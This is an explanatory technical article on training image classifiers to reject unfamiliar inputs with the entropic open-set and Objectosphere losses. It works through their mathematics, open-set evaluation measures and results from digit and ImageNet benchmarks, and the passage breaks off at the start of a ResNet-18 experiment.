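# Objectosphere and entropic open-set losses: training networks to give unfamiliar inputs small features

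## Recognising known classes and rejecting everything else

Open-set recognition means sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes and rejecting any input that belongs to none of them. An ordinary classifier only does the sorting. Given the letter A, a network trained on the ten handwritten digits can only output a digit, and it will often do so with high confidence. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a diagnostic tool trained on five skin conditions classifies a sixth as one of the five.

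*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced two training objectives for this task, the entropic open-set loss and the Objectosphere loss. Both rely on examples of things the network should reject. The entropic open-set loss pushes the class probabilities for these examples towards equality, and the Objectosphere loss also pushes the network's internal response to them towards zero.

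Adding more classes does not remove the difficulty, because some inputs will always fall outside the list. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) point out in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* that the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a standard test for image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, while WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, has more than 100,000.

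Open-set recognition involves both rejecting inputs from new classes and correctly labelling those from known classes, so an evaluation should measure both. The related field of out-of-distribution detection is concerned only with whether an input differs from the training data, and the difference may be in class, style or image quality.

### From image to probabilities

A classifier of the kind at issue here works in stages. Most of the network, the backbone, turns the image x into a list of numbers, the activations of the last hidden layer. This list is the feature vector, F(x). Its Euclidean length, ||F(x)||, is the feature norm, which many papers call the feature magnitude. A linear layer then computes one number per class, the logit z_c, by multiplying the feature vector with a weight vector w_c that belongs to class c. Finally the softmax function turns the C logits into C probabilities:

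p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C))

A digit classifier assigns probabilities that add up to 1 across the ten digits, even when the input is a letter, a photograph of a horse or a patch of noise. The obvious remedy is to set a threshold, accepting the top class if its probability (the softmax score) is high enough and otherwise rejecting the input. This works if the classifier spreads the probability over many classes when the input is unfamiliar, which it often does not do.

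Part of the reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If three classes have logits of 6, 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.98, and it gets the same probability with logits of 1, −3 and −5. A class can therefore receive a probability near 1 even when nothing in the network responded very strongly to the input. Matan and colleagues noted this in 1990 in work on handwritten characters, as Dhamija and colleagues recount.

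The feature norm enters through the logits. If the linear layer has no constant (bias) terms, then

z_c = ||w_c|| · ||F(x)|| · cos α_c

where α_c is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class c. Halve the feature vector without turning it and every logit halves. The logits 6, 2 and 0 become 3, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.98 to 0.84. Short feature vectors therefore tend to give flatter probabilities. But the softmax score mixes length with direction, and an input with a middling norm that points squarely at one class can still score close to 1. Someone who wants to know how strongly the network responded has to look at the norm itself, or at the logits before softmax.

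### Known, negative and unknown classes

Dhamija and colleagues start from the set of all possible classes, which they take to be infinite. The network must recognise a finite number C of these, the known classes, and reject everything else. The classes to be rejected differ only in whether they supply training examples. Those that do are the negative classes, or negatives, and those that appear only at test time are the unknown classes, or unknowns. The negatives can never be more than a small sample of what must be rejected, so a method that trains on them relies on what the network learns from that sample carrying over to the rest.

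Terminology varies between papers. This text uses "negatives" for what Dhamija and colleagues call background, garbage or "known unknown" classes, and "unknowns" for what they call "unknown unknowns". van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, keep "known unknown" and list outlier images, natural adversarial examples and negative samples as other names for it. Palechor and colleagues found "known unknown" more confusing than helpful and switched to "negative".

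There are three ways to train with a set of negatives, all using the same cross-entropy loss. For a single training image, this loss is −Σ t_c log p_c, where t_c is the target for class c. If the image belongs to a known class, t_c is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

- Ignore the negatives, train on the known classes alone, and hope that a threshold on the score will do.
- Give the network an extra output, number C+1, whose target is 1 for negatives. This is the background class.
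- Keep the C outputs and set every target to 1/C for negatives, which asks for uniform probabilities. This is the entropic open-set loss, to which the Objectosphere loss adds a demand on the feature norm.

### Feature norms in a digit network

The idea of using the norm came from an observation about a network trained in the first of these ways. Dhamija and colleagues used ordinary softmax to train LeNet++, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The network's last hidden layer has only two units, so each feature vector can be plotted as a point. They then gave the network about 10,000 handwritten characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, which were not in its training data.

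The feature norm averaged 94.9 on test digits (standard deviation 27.5) and 32.3 on Devanagari characters (standard deviation 18.5). The network generally responded more weakly to the foreign characters, even though nobody had trained it to do so.

The norms did not separate the two groups cleanly. One standard deviation below the digit mean is 67 and one above the Devanagari mean is 51, so most of each group is separate from the other, but the ranges overlap at two standard deviations. In the plot, many Devanagari points lie on top of the digit clusters. The softmax scores separated the groups less well. Most of the Devanagari characters received a high probability for some digit, and any threshold strict enough to reject them would also have rejected most of the real digits. The entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, averaged 0.32 for the Devanagari characters,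 far below the 2.30 (in natural logarithms) that ten equal probabilities would have given, even though the norms had dropped by two thirds.

Dhamija and colleagues concluded that the norm carries information about whether an input is unfamiliar, and set out to exaggerate the difference between known and unknown inputs by training. The inference is reasonable, but it comes from one small network with only two feature dimensions, and the ordinary softmax loss does not guarantee the pattern. For modern large networks, Cruz and colleagues (2024) report the reverse, with unknown samples having larger norms than known ones, which they call surprising. Van den Bergh and colleagues, who trained networks from scratch on parts of ImageNet, again found smaller norms for unknowns. The direction of the gap seems to depend on the network and how it was trained. This is a reason for caution about methods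 that only measure the norm of an existing network, but it is less of a concern for methods that train the norm to behave in a certain way.

### Measuring two abilities at once

An open-set classifier can fail by accepting an unknown input, rejecting a known one, or accepting a known one under the wrong label. Dhamija and colleagues proposed computing one rate on known test samples and another on unknown ones. The classifier accepts a sample if its acceptance score, for instance its softmax score, is at or above a threshold θ.

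The correct classification rate, CCR(θ), is the share of known samples that the classifier both accepts and labels correctly. The false positive rate, FPR(θ), is the share of unknown samples that it accepts. Lowering θ can raise either rate but never reduces it. Plotting CCR against FPR for all thresholds gives the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which is adapted from a curve used in face recognition. At the right-hand end of the curve, where the classifier accepts everything, CCR equals closed-set accuracy, the accuracy on known classes. The area under the curve is called AUOSCR.

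For example, suppose four known test samples score 0.98, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, and the classifier labels all of them correctly except the one at 0.70. Four unknown samples score 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30.

| Threshold | Knowns accepted with the right label | CCR | Unknowns accepted | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 |
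| 0.35 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |

The curve has a CCR of 0.50 for FPRs from 0 to 0.50 and a CCR of 0.75 for FPRs from 0.50 to 1, so AUOSCR is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. AUOSCR is also the fraction of all pairs of one known and one unknown sample in which the known sample is correctly labelled and has the higher score. Here, that is 10 of 16 pairs, or 0.625. AUOSCR therefore cannot exceed closed-set accuracy, which is 0.75 in this example.

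Many papers report closed-set accuracy together with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC counts the same pairs but ignores the labels, which gives 13/16, or 0.81. If the classifier had labelled the sample at 0.70 correctly, AUROC would still be 0.81, although the system would be better. Closed-set accuracy ignores the unknowns, so it would still be 0.75 if all four had scored 0.99, even though no threshold could then admit a known sample without admitting every unknown. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, "vigorously discourage" AUROC for open-set work, arguing that it evaluates only out-of-distribution detection. Van den Bergh and colleagues use it as a diagnostic alongside AUOSCR. That seems right, since a method that gains AUROC while losing accuracy has a different defect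 from one that does the opposite.

Older measures have their own problems. Dhamija and colleagues made one method's plot of accuracy against the confidence threshold look better by squaring all its scores, even though squaring does not change the order of the scores or any decision the system could make. Such rescaling does not change OSCR curves. The macro-F1 score averages a balance of precision and recall over classes. Palechor and colleagues object that it sets a separate threshold for each class, often tuned on the test data, so one image can count as two known classes and as unknown at the same time.

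AUOSCR has its critics too. Most applications tolerate few false positives, so the left end of the curve matters most, and researchers usually draw the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale or quote CCR at an FPR of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. The area gives that end almost no weight: everything below an FPR of 0.01 makes up a hundredth of the axis. Bisgin and colleagues add a technical objection. Softmax scores pile up at 1 to within the computer's precision. If 3% of the unknowns sit there, no threshold short of rejecting everything brings FPR below 3%, and the curve simply stops. Curves that stop at different places have areas that one cannot strictly compare. (The four authors of that paper are also among the five of the 2026 study by van den Bergh and colleagues, which uses AUOSCR as one of its two main measures, so the objection was evidently not fatal.)

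Nor does the area tell anyone where to put the threshold. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, complain that evaluations tune thresholds on the test set, which nobody can do in practice. The case they have in mind, as *COSTARR* (2025) retells it, is an engineer who must know the overall accuracy of a system before deploying it. Their measure, operational open-set accuracy or OOSA, fixes one threshold on validation data made up of known samples and stand-ins for the unknowns, and then applies it unchanged to the test data:

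OOSA = a · CCR(θ) + (1 − a) · (1 − FPR(θ))

The weight a is the share of known samples in the test set, so OOSA is the fraction of all test samples that the system handles correctly. In the example a is 0.5, and the best threshold in the table, 0.85, would give 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. If the stand-ins in the validation data had scored so low that a threshold of 0.35 looked ideal, OOSA on the test data would be only 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.50. A badly chosen threshold therefore lowers OOSA but never affects AUOSCR. However, OOSA also depends on which stand-ins the evaluator chose, and for methods trained on negatives these are usually more samples of the same negative classes.

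All these figures are averages over the known classes. Palechor and colleagues warn that a network can have a respectable CCR even if it always gets one class right and never gets another right.

### Two test beds

Much of the later evidence comes from two families of benchmark. The smaller is CIFAR+N, which is built from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Usually, 4 classes from CIFAR-10 are known and N classes from CIFAR-100 are unknown, with N either 10 or 50. This form of the benchmark has no negatives for training, so Van den Bergh and colleagues drew another N classes at random from the rest of CIFAR-100. They repeated the procedure in five trials and averaged the results.

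Palechor and colleagues designed the large test bed because they distrusted small ones. When a test has only a few known classes and draws its unknowns at random or from another dataset, rejection may be easy for reasons unrelated to the method, and the similarity between the known, negative and unknown classes is unclear. The researchers used the WordNet tree to build three protocols from the 1,000 ImageNet challenge classes, deliberately varying that similarity.

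| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes | Test images: known / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116: all dogs | 67: other four-legged animals | 166: non-animals | 5,800 / 8,300 |
| P2 | 30: about half of the hunting dogs | 31: the other hunting dogs | 55: other four-legged animals | 1,500 / 2,750 |
| P3 | 151: mixed animals, plants and objects | 97: from the same mixture | 164: from the same mixture | 7,550 / 8,200 |

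In P1, the known classes are hard to classify because they include 116 dog breeds, but unknowns such as trucks are easy to reject because they don't look much like dogs. In P3, the known classes are easier to tell apart because they differ more from one another, but the unknowns are harder to reject because they come from the same branches of the tree and are likely to share textures and shapes with the known classes. P2 lies between the two, because its unknowns are not dogs but many have fur. It is also small enough for researchers to try many settings. The training and validation sets contain only images of known and negative classes. The test images, 50 per class, come from a separate part of ImageNet and include the unknowns.

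On P2, an FPR of 0.001 allows only two false positives among 2,750 images, so the CCR at that point depends on a couple of images. OOSA depends on the share of unknowns in the test set. A system that rejected every image would have a CCR and an FPR of zero, and its OOSA would equal that share, which is 0.59 on P1, 0.65 on P2 and 0.52 on P3. An OOSA of 0.70 on P2 is therefore only 0.05 better than rejecting everything.

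How close the negatives are to the known classes depends partly on what they are compared with. Bisgin and colleagues describe the negatives of P1 as close to the known classes, which is reasonable because a wolf is closer to a terrier than a truck is. Van den Bergh and colleagues class the same protocol as having low similarity between the two groups, which is also reasonable when it is compared with P2, where the negatives are themselves breeds of hunting dog. The WordNet tree groups classes by meaning, and Palechor and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether classes near each other in the tree also look alike to a network.

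## How the entropic open-set and Objectosphere losses work

### Why the origin

Suppose a network is trained to classify digits and reject letters. If it has a background class, training gathers the letters in one region of feature space, where output C+1 has the largest logit. Dhamija and colleagues see this as a limitation because all letters have to go to that region, even those that closely resemble digits. For example, a handwritten l shares its vertical stroke with a 1, and a q shares its loop with a 9.

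The losses are instead meant to move the letters toward the origin, the point where every feature is zero. In a network without bias terms, shortening a feature vector doesn't change the order of the logits. The region where a given class has the largest logit is therefore a cone, and the cones of all known classes meet at the origin. An unfamiliar input can share features with a known class, so an l may lie in the cone of the 1 and a q in the cone of the 9, as long as the network responds weakly to both and they stay near the origin.

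To gather the letters in one region, a network also needs features that identify them as letters. A network that only has to respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs doesn't need to find anything that an l, a q and a photograph of a horse have in common, so it might be able to use that capacity to tell the digits apart. Dhamija and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility, and the saving can only be partial, because the network must still find what distinguishes an l from a 1 to respond weakly to the l and strongly to the 1.

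The drawback is that all rejected inputs end up close together. *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning* (2019) argues that this makes it difficult to separate the individual unknown classes later. This matters much more for a system meant to discover new classes among its rejected inputs than for one that only has to reject them.

### The entropic open-set loss

Nobody knows which known class a negative belongs to, because it belongs to none, so Dhamija and colleagues give it the distribution that favours no class. The entropic open-set loss (EOS) for a training image x is

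J_E(x) = −log p_c, if x belongs to known class c

J_E(x) = −(1/C) · (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_C), if x is a negative

The second line is the cross-entropy with every target set to 1/C. It needs so little change to the training code that Dhamija and colleagues advertised a one-line implementation in their conference slides. EOS has no coefficient to weight negatives against known samples, but Outlier Exposure later added one.

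*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) shows that the gradient of the loss on a negative is the average of the gradients that all C labels would produce. Training a digit network on the letter l in this way is equivalent to training it on that letter ten times, once with each digit's label, at a tenth of the usual weight. The gradients from these conflicting labels cancel when the network assigns all ten digits equal probability.

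To see that this is the minimum, substitute log p_c = z_c − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)) into the second line. The result is

J_E(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)) − (z_1 + … + z_C)/C

which is the log-sum-exp of the logits minus their mean. The exponential function is convex, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average logit, and the two are equal only if all logits are equal. Taking logarithms, the log-sum-exp is at least log C plus the mean. The loss on a negative therefore never falls below log C, and it reaches log C exactly when the logits are equal. (Dhamija and colleagues prove the same result with a Taylor expansion.)

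The gradient with respect to a logit is the probability minus the target. For a negative,

∂J_E/∂z_c = p_c − 1/C

∂J_E/∂F = (p_1 − 1/C) · w_1 + … + (p_C − 1/C) · w_C

Logits with more than their share of the probability go down and the rest go up.

In a network with three known classes and two features, the weight vectors might be w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87), which have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. A negative with the feature vector F = (3, 0), which points in the same direction as w_1, has logits of 3, −1.5 and −1.5 and probabilities of 0.978, 0.011 and 0.011. The mean logit is zero, so the loss equals the log-sum-exp, 3.02, compared with a minimum of log 3 = 1.10. The gradient is (0.645, −0.322, −0.322) with respect to the logits and (0.967, 0) with respect to F. Training changes the network to move F against this gradient, which in this example is straight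 towards the origin.

If the same feature vector came from a known sample of class 1, the loss would be only 0.022 and the gradient (−0.033, 0). The sample would move outwards, but the push would be about thirty times weaker. The push on known samples therefore weakens as they move out, and the feature length at which it fades depends on the weight vectors. For a probability of 0.99, F has to be 3.5 long in the direction of w_1, but 1.8 would be enough if the weight vectors were twice as long.

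Huang and colleagues identify the EOS loss, up to a constant, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the network's probabilities, which measures how far those probabilities are from uniform. Despite the loss's name, this is not quite the same as their entropy. Both quantities are best when the probabilities are equal, but they differ a good deal elsewhere. Ludwig's *Open-Set Recognition*, the documentation of a machine-learning toolkit, describes a version that maximises the entropy itself. In the example, this version would give a gradient of 0.096 for the first logit instead of 0.645. At F = (6, 0), where the network is more confident, it gives 0.002, while EOS gives 0.666. The entropy version is therefore weakest for the negatives that the network assigns to a known class with near certainty, which are the ones that most need correcting.

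The last layer also learns from negatives. The gradient with respect to the weight vector w_c is (p_c − 1/C) · F, the output error times the feature vector, so a negative whose features are already close to the origin has almost no effect on the weights. Huang and colleagues use the size of this gradient as an acceptance score for networks trained without negatives, because it is usually larger for familiar inputs.

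### Uniform probabilities away from the origin

EOS has no explicit term for the feature norm, but Theorem 1 of Dhamija and colleagues shows that its loss on a negative is minimal at the origin, F = 0, if the linear layer has no bias terms. Each logit is the product of a weight vector with F, so at F = 0 all the logits equal zero, and the loss is minimal when the logits are equal.

The theorem does not make the origin the only minimum. Dhamija and colleagues point out that there may be feature vectors at right angles to all the weight vectors, which also give logits of zero. The full set is slightly larger, because the logits only have to be equal, whatever their common value. This amounts to C − 1 linear conditions on F:

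(w_2 − w_1) · F = 0, …, (w_C − w_1) · F = 0

The feature vectors that make the softmax uniform form a subspace of at least M − C + 1 dimensions, where M is the number of features and C is the number of known classes. The larger network in the 2018 experiments had 1,024 features and ten known classes, so its subspace had at least 1,015 dimensions. A negative's feature vector can lie anywhere in this subspace, at any distance from the origin, and still give the lowest possible loss.

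The coefficients p_c − 1/C in the formula for ∂J_E/∂F add up to zero, so the gradient has no component along any direction in which all logits change equally. EOS therefore moves a feature vector towards the subspace where all logits are equal, but never along it. The feature norm may still shrink, because all the features come from the same backbone and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) keeps the weights small. Dhamija and colleagues observe low norms for negatives after training with EOS, but also some overlap with the norms of known samples. They do not find the overlap surprising, because nothing in the loss forces the two sets of norms apart. Van den Bergh and colleagues call EOS's effect on the norm implicit control, and use "explicit" only for Objectosphere.

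The two-feature LeNet++ cannot show the problem clearly. Equal logits for ten classes impose nine conditions on two features, and only the origin meets them all unless the differences between weight vectors are all parallel. Plots of two-dimensional features therefore make EOS look more like Objectosphere than it may be in a wide network, where nonzero features can also meet the conditions.

Dhamija and colleagues worry that if a negative has uniform probabilities but a long feature vector F, a small perturbation could quickly make the probabilities uneven. This depends on the perturbation. The last layer is linear, so adding a fixed small vector to F changes the logits by the same amount wherever F is. But turning F by a fixed angle changes the logits more when F is long. A short vector therefore keeps the probabilities nearly uniform in any direction, while a long one does so only if its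 direction stays clear of the known classes. If the example had a third feature that none of the three weight vectors used, F = (0, 0, 50) would make all the logits zero. Turning this F by 5 degrees towards w_1 makes the first feature 4.4 and raises the probability of class 1 from 0.33 to above 0.99. The same turn applied to a vector of length 1 raises it to only 0.36.

### The Objectosphere loss

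The Objectosphere loss adds a term for the norm:

J_O(x) = J_E(x) + λ · (max(ξ − ||F(x)||, 0))², if x belongs to a known class

J_O(x) = J_E(x) + λ · ||F(x)||², if x is a negative

Here ξ is a minimum norm for known samples and λ sets the weight of the new term. The term penalizes a known sample with a norm below ξ by the square of the shortfall. It does not penalize known samples with norms of ξ or more, so their norms have no upper limit. It penalizes a negative sample for any norm above zero. Dhamija and colleagues call the region beyond radius ξ, where known samples are supposed to lie, the Objectosphere.

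The penalty on negatives adds 2λF to the gradient. This term points directly away from the origin whatever the weight vectors are, so training always moves the features inwards. The table shows the penalty's effect in the three-feature example, with λ = 0.01.

| Feature vector of a negative | EOS | Size of EOS gradient | Size of penalty gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 3.02 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
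| (1, 0, 0) | 1.37 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| (0, 0, 50) | 1.10 | 0 | 1.00 |

At this value of λ, EOS supplies nearly all of the gradient for an unknown sample while its feature vector points at a class. The penalty supplies the gradient where EOS has none. For known samples below the margin, the penalty adds a gradient of size 2λ(ξ − ||F||), which lengthens the feature vector without turning it. With ξ = 5 and λ = 0.01, a known sample of class 1 at (3, 0, 0) receives a push of 0.04 from the penalty and 0.033 from cross-entropy.

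Theorem 2 states that, without bias terms, the Objectosphere loss on a negative is minimal if and only if F = 0. This follows because J_E is at least log C and the penalty is at least zero, so their sum is at least log C. The sum equals log C at F = 0. Everywhere else the penalty is positive, so the sum is larger. This argument also covers feature vectors whose logits are equal but not zero, a case that Dhamija and colleagues leave out of their proof.

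Both theorems depend on the logits having no bias terms. Suppose that class 1 in the two-feature example has a bias of 1, so that its logit is 1 even at the origin. The class probabilities at F = 0 are then 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. EOS is lowest at F = (−0.67, 0), where the three logits are equal. The Objectosphere loss still has one minimum, but it is a compromise between equal logits and a short feature vector. With λ = 0.01 the minimum is at (−0.64, 0), where class 1 has a probability of 0.34, and with λ = 1 it is at (−0.14, 0), where that probability is 0.52. With this bias, a heavier penalty brings negatives closer to the origin but makes the network more confident that they belong to class 1.

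Training can reduce the conflict by making the biases equal, but leaving them out is simpler. The loss function in *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.objectosphere*, from the out-of-distribution detection library pytorch-ood, takes logits and features as separate inputs, so the user has to remove the biases when building the network. Ludwig penalises the norm of the logits instead of the features. If all logits are zero, the probabilities are uniform with or without biases, but the feature vector can still be long, because changing it in a direction at right angles to all the weight vectors doesn't affect the logits. The larger network has at least 1,014 independent directions of this kind.

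The theorems cover a single negative from the training set and assume that its feature vector can be chosen freely. In a real network, all images share a backbone, so moving one image's features to the origin may also move those of other images. This is most problematic when an image could pass for either a known class or a negative, because its feature vector cannot be both at the origin and beyond ξ. The theorems do not cover inputs from unknown classes, since no such input appears in either loss. Dhamija and colleagues' description of their approach as "theoretically grounded" therefore fits the target they set for negatives, but whether the features of unknowns also move to the origin is an empirical question.

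### Choosing ξ and λ

Training with EOS takes about as much computation as training with a background class. Objectosphere adds two settings, ξ and λ, which Dhamija and colleagues acknowledge make the network harder to train. They suggest choosing these by what they call cross-class calibration, which means training on some of the negative classes, say half, and testing how well the network rejects the rest. The held-out classes stand in for unknowns, so the procedure favors settings that carry over to new classes. It requires a separate training run for each combination of settings, and the network trains on fewer negative classes during calibration than in the final run. One of the paper's conference reviewers judged the loss a better choice than ordinary softmax "given the added complexity and proper tuning" of λ.

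The two settings, ξ and λ, are not independent. If ξ is tripled, the network can triple all its feature vectors and divide its weight vectors by three, which leaves every logit, and hence EOS, unchanged. The negatives' norms and the known samples' shortfalls both triple, so the penalties grow ninefold, just as if ξ had stayed the same and λ had been multiplied by nine. Learning rate and weight decay aside, only the product λξ² matters, which is the penalty for a known sample at the origin. Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, likewise note that a larger ξ lengthens feature vectors, including those of unknowns, and that smaller weights in the last layer can compensate. A larger gap between the norms of knowns and unknowns is therefore not an improvement in itself if both norms have grown by the same factor.

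For the same reason, a value of ξ that works in one network may be useless in another. The pytorch-ood library sets both ξ and λ to 1 by default. In the LeNet++ network trained with ordinary softmax, the feature vectors of digits had an average norm of 95, so a margin of 1 would affect hardly any known sample.

Eight years after the loss first appeared, Van den Bergh and colleagues found no recommended values for ξ and λ, so they ran a grid search. They tried ξ = 10, 20 and 30 with λ = 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and kept the combination with the highest AUOSCR on validation data.

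| Benchmark | Chosen ξ | Chosen λ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10, five trials | 10 in all five | 0.01 in four, 0.001 in one |
| CIFAR+50, five trials | 10 in four, 20 in one | 0.01 in three, 0.001 in two |
| P1 | 30 | 0.001 |
| P2 | 20 | 0.001 |
| P3 | 10 | 0.001 |

Many of the chosen values are at the edge of the grid, so better ones may lie outside it. The ImageNet validation images also come from the same negative classes as the training images. This makes validation a weaker test than cross-class calibration, because a network can do well by rejecting new images of negative classes it has already seen.

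Their ξ also has a slightly different meaning than in 2018. They print the penalty on known samples as λ · max(0, ξ − ||F||²), which compares ξ with the squared norm, so the margin is the square root of ξ, or 5.5, 4.5 and 3.2 on the three ImageNet protocols. The original loss pushes a short feature vector outward with a force of size 2λ(ξ − ||F||), which is largest near the origin, while the force in the printed version has size 2λ||F|| and shrinks to zero there. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the penalty did almost nothing to move a known sample away from the origin once it had slipped close to it. This could matter for results in which known classes shrink towards the origin, where the original loss pushes hardest.

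### The scaled score

Both losses leave the user free to accept or reject inputs by the ordinary softmax score. A network trained with Objectosphere offers more, because training has deliberately separated the norms of known samples and negatives. Dhamija and colleagues therefore propose a scaled score, the product of the softmax score and the feature norm:

score(x) = max_c p_c(x) · ||F(x)||

Suppose an unknown sample has a softmax score of 0.95 and a feature norm of 2, while a known sample has a softmax score of 0.80 and a norm of 12. The unknown ranks higher by softmax score alone, but multiplying each score by the norm gives 1.9 for the unknown and 9.6 for the known sample. The predicted class stays the same because the norm multiplies all C probabilities equally. The scaled score is not a probability, and a threshold that works for one network will not work for another trained with a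 different ξ. In the 2018 experiments, scaling helped the 1,024-feature network but not LeNet++.

pytorch-ood multiplies the softmax score by the norm of the logits instead. The choice can reverse a ranking. In the three-feature example, an input at (0, 0, 50) has a softmax score of 0.33 and a scaled score of 16.7, far above the 2.9 of an input at (3, 0, 0). With the norm of the logits, the scores are 0 and 3.6. The feature norm counts everything the network responded to, while the logit norm counts only what bears on the known classes. If Objectosphere training had worked perfectly on an unfamiliar input, the difference would not matter, because both norms would be close to zero.

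Vareto and colleagues also tried scores that use the feature norm, but reported several unresolved issues with them. They settled on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of a face's feature vector with the average direction for each enrolled person and ignores the vector's length. So any benefit from Objectosphere in their system must come from how training changes the directions of feature vectors.

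## What the losses achieved in first tests and later applications

### Digits against letters and photographs

Dhamija and colleagues first tried both losses on LeNet++, the small network with two features. The known classes were the ten MNIST digits, and the negatives were handwritten Latin letters from a NIST collection. The unknowns were 10,032 Devanagari characters, 18,724 NotMNIST images of the letters A to J in computer fonts, and 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. For comparison, the researchers trained one network on digits alone with ordinary softmax and another with a background class for the letters. The table gives the CCR of each network at three FPRs.

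| Unknowns | FPR | Ordinary softmax | Background class | EOS | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 0.001 | 0 | 0.440 | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Devanagari | 0.01 | 0.078 | 0.753 | 0.958 | 0.966 |
| Devanagari | 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| NotMNIST | 0.001 | 0.340 | 0.718 | 0.858 | 0.897 |
| NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.907 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| NotMNIST | 0.1 | 0.829 | 0.962 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
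| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.862 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.929 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.981 | 0.979 |

At an FPR of 0.01 on Devanagari, about 100 of the 10,032 characters are accepted as digits. At this rate, the ordinary softmax network accepted and correctly labelled 7.8% of the digits. Adding a background class raised this to 75.3%, while EOS reached 95.8% and Objectosphere 96.6%. The background-class and EOS networks trained on the same letters, so the 20-point difference between them comes from the training target, not the extra data.

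Objectosphere's CCR was less than one point higher than that of EOS at this FPR, but 3.6 points higher at an FPR of 0.001, which allows only ten Devanagari characters to be mistaken for digits. Dhamija and colleagues report CCRs of 0.714 for EOS and 0.735 for Objectosphere at an FPR of 0.0001, which allows only one. Across all three datasets and four FPRs, Objectosphere had a higher CCR than EOS in seven comparisons and a lower one in five. Four of those five were on CIFAR-10, where the two differed by less than 0.01 and even ordinary softmax did well, since photographs look nothing like digits.

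NotMNIST is a weaker test of new classes than it appears, because its letters A to J are also among the negatives and only their style is new to the network. Devanagari is therefore the only one of the three datasets whose classes are both new and similar to the digits, and the four methods differ most on it.

Dhamija and colleagues report that their losses also clearly beat two published methods. One was Bendale and Boult's OpenMax, which models the features of each known class after training and uses these models to estimate the probability that an input is unknown. The other was an ensemble of networks trained on digits and on digits altered to mislead a classifier. Neither method trained on letters as negative examples, which may explain their lower results as much as the choice of loss does.

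### What happened to the norms

In the same experiment, Dhamija and colleagues tested the theory directly by measuring the entropy of the probabilities and the feature norm for the digits and the Devanagari characters. The table shows means, with standard deviations for the norms.

| Training | Entropy, digits | Entropy, Devanagari | Norm, digits | Norm, Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.015 | 0.318 | 94.9 ± 27.5 | 32.3 ± 18.5 |
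| EOS | 0.050 | 1.984 | 50.1 ± 17.4 | 1.50 ± 2.50 |
| Objectosphere | 0.056 | 2.031 | 76.8 ± 28.6 | 2.19 ± 4.73 |

Both losses worked as designed on characters from Devanagari, a script absent from training. The entropy for these characters rose to 86% of its maximum of 2.30 with EOS and to 88% with Objectosphere, while the entropy for digits stayed close to zero.

Surprisingly, EOS, which has no term for the norm, left the Devanagari characters closer to the origin on average than Objectosphere did. Dhamija and colleagues credit Objectosphere with the greatest separation, and it did produce the largest difference between the mean norms of the digits and the Devanagari characters, 74.6 against 48.6 for EOS. But a network can enlarge that difference by scaling up all its features. The digits' mean norm was 33 times that of the Devanagari characters with EOS, 35 times with Objectosphere and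 3 times with ordinary softmax. Divided by the typical standard deviation of the two groups, the difference was slightly larger with EOS, at 3.9 against 3.6. Both the ratio and this standardized difference are rough measures for skewed distributions, but neither suggests that the norm penalty contributed much in this network.

This is to be expected with only two features, where EOS alone leaves negatives little room away from the origin. Dhamija and colleagues found that EOS matched or beat Objectosphere on LeNet++ with some random initialisations, and they also suggest the narrow feature space as the reason. Their table of CCRs gives one figure per method, with no spread over repeated runs, so gaps of a point or less between the two losses are weak evidence of a real difference.

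### Photographs and a wider network

A network with many features is a better test of the penalty because its feature vectors can satisfy EOS while far from the origin. In their second experiment, Dhamija and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network, with a layer of 1,024 features. The ten CIFAR-10 classes were the known classes. Half of the CIFAR-100 superclasses, which are groups of related classes, served as negatives and the other half as unknowns. The researchers also tested on SVHN, a collection of 26,032 photographed house numbers. The last column of the table uses the scaled score, which is the softmax score multiplied by the feature norm.

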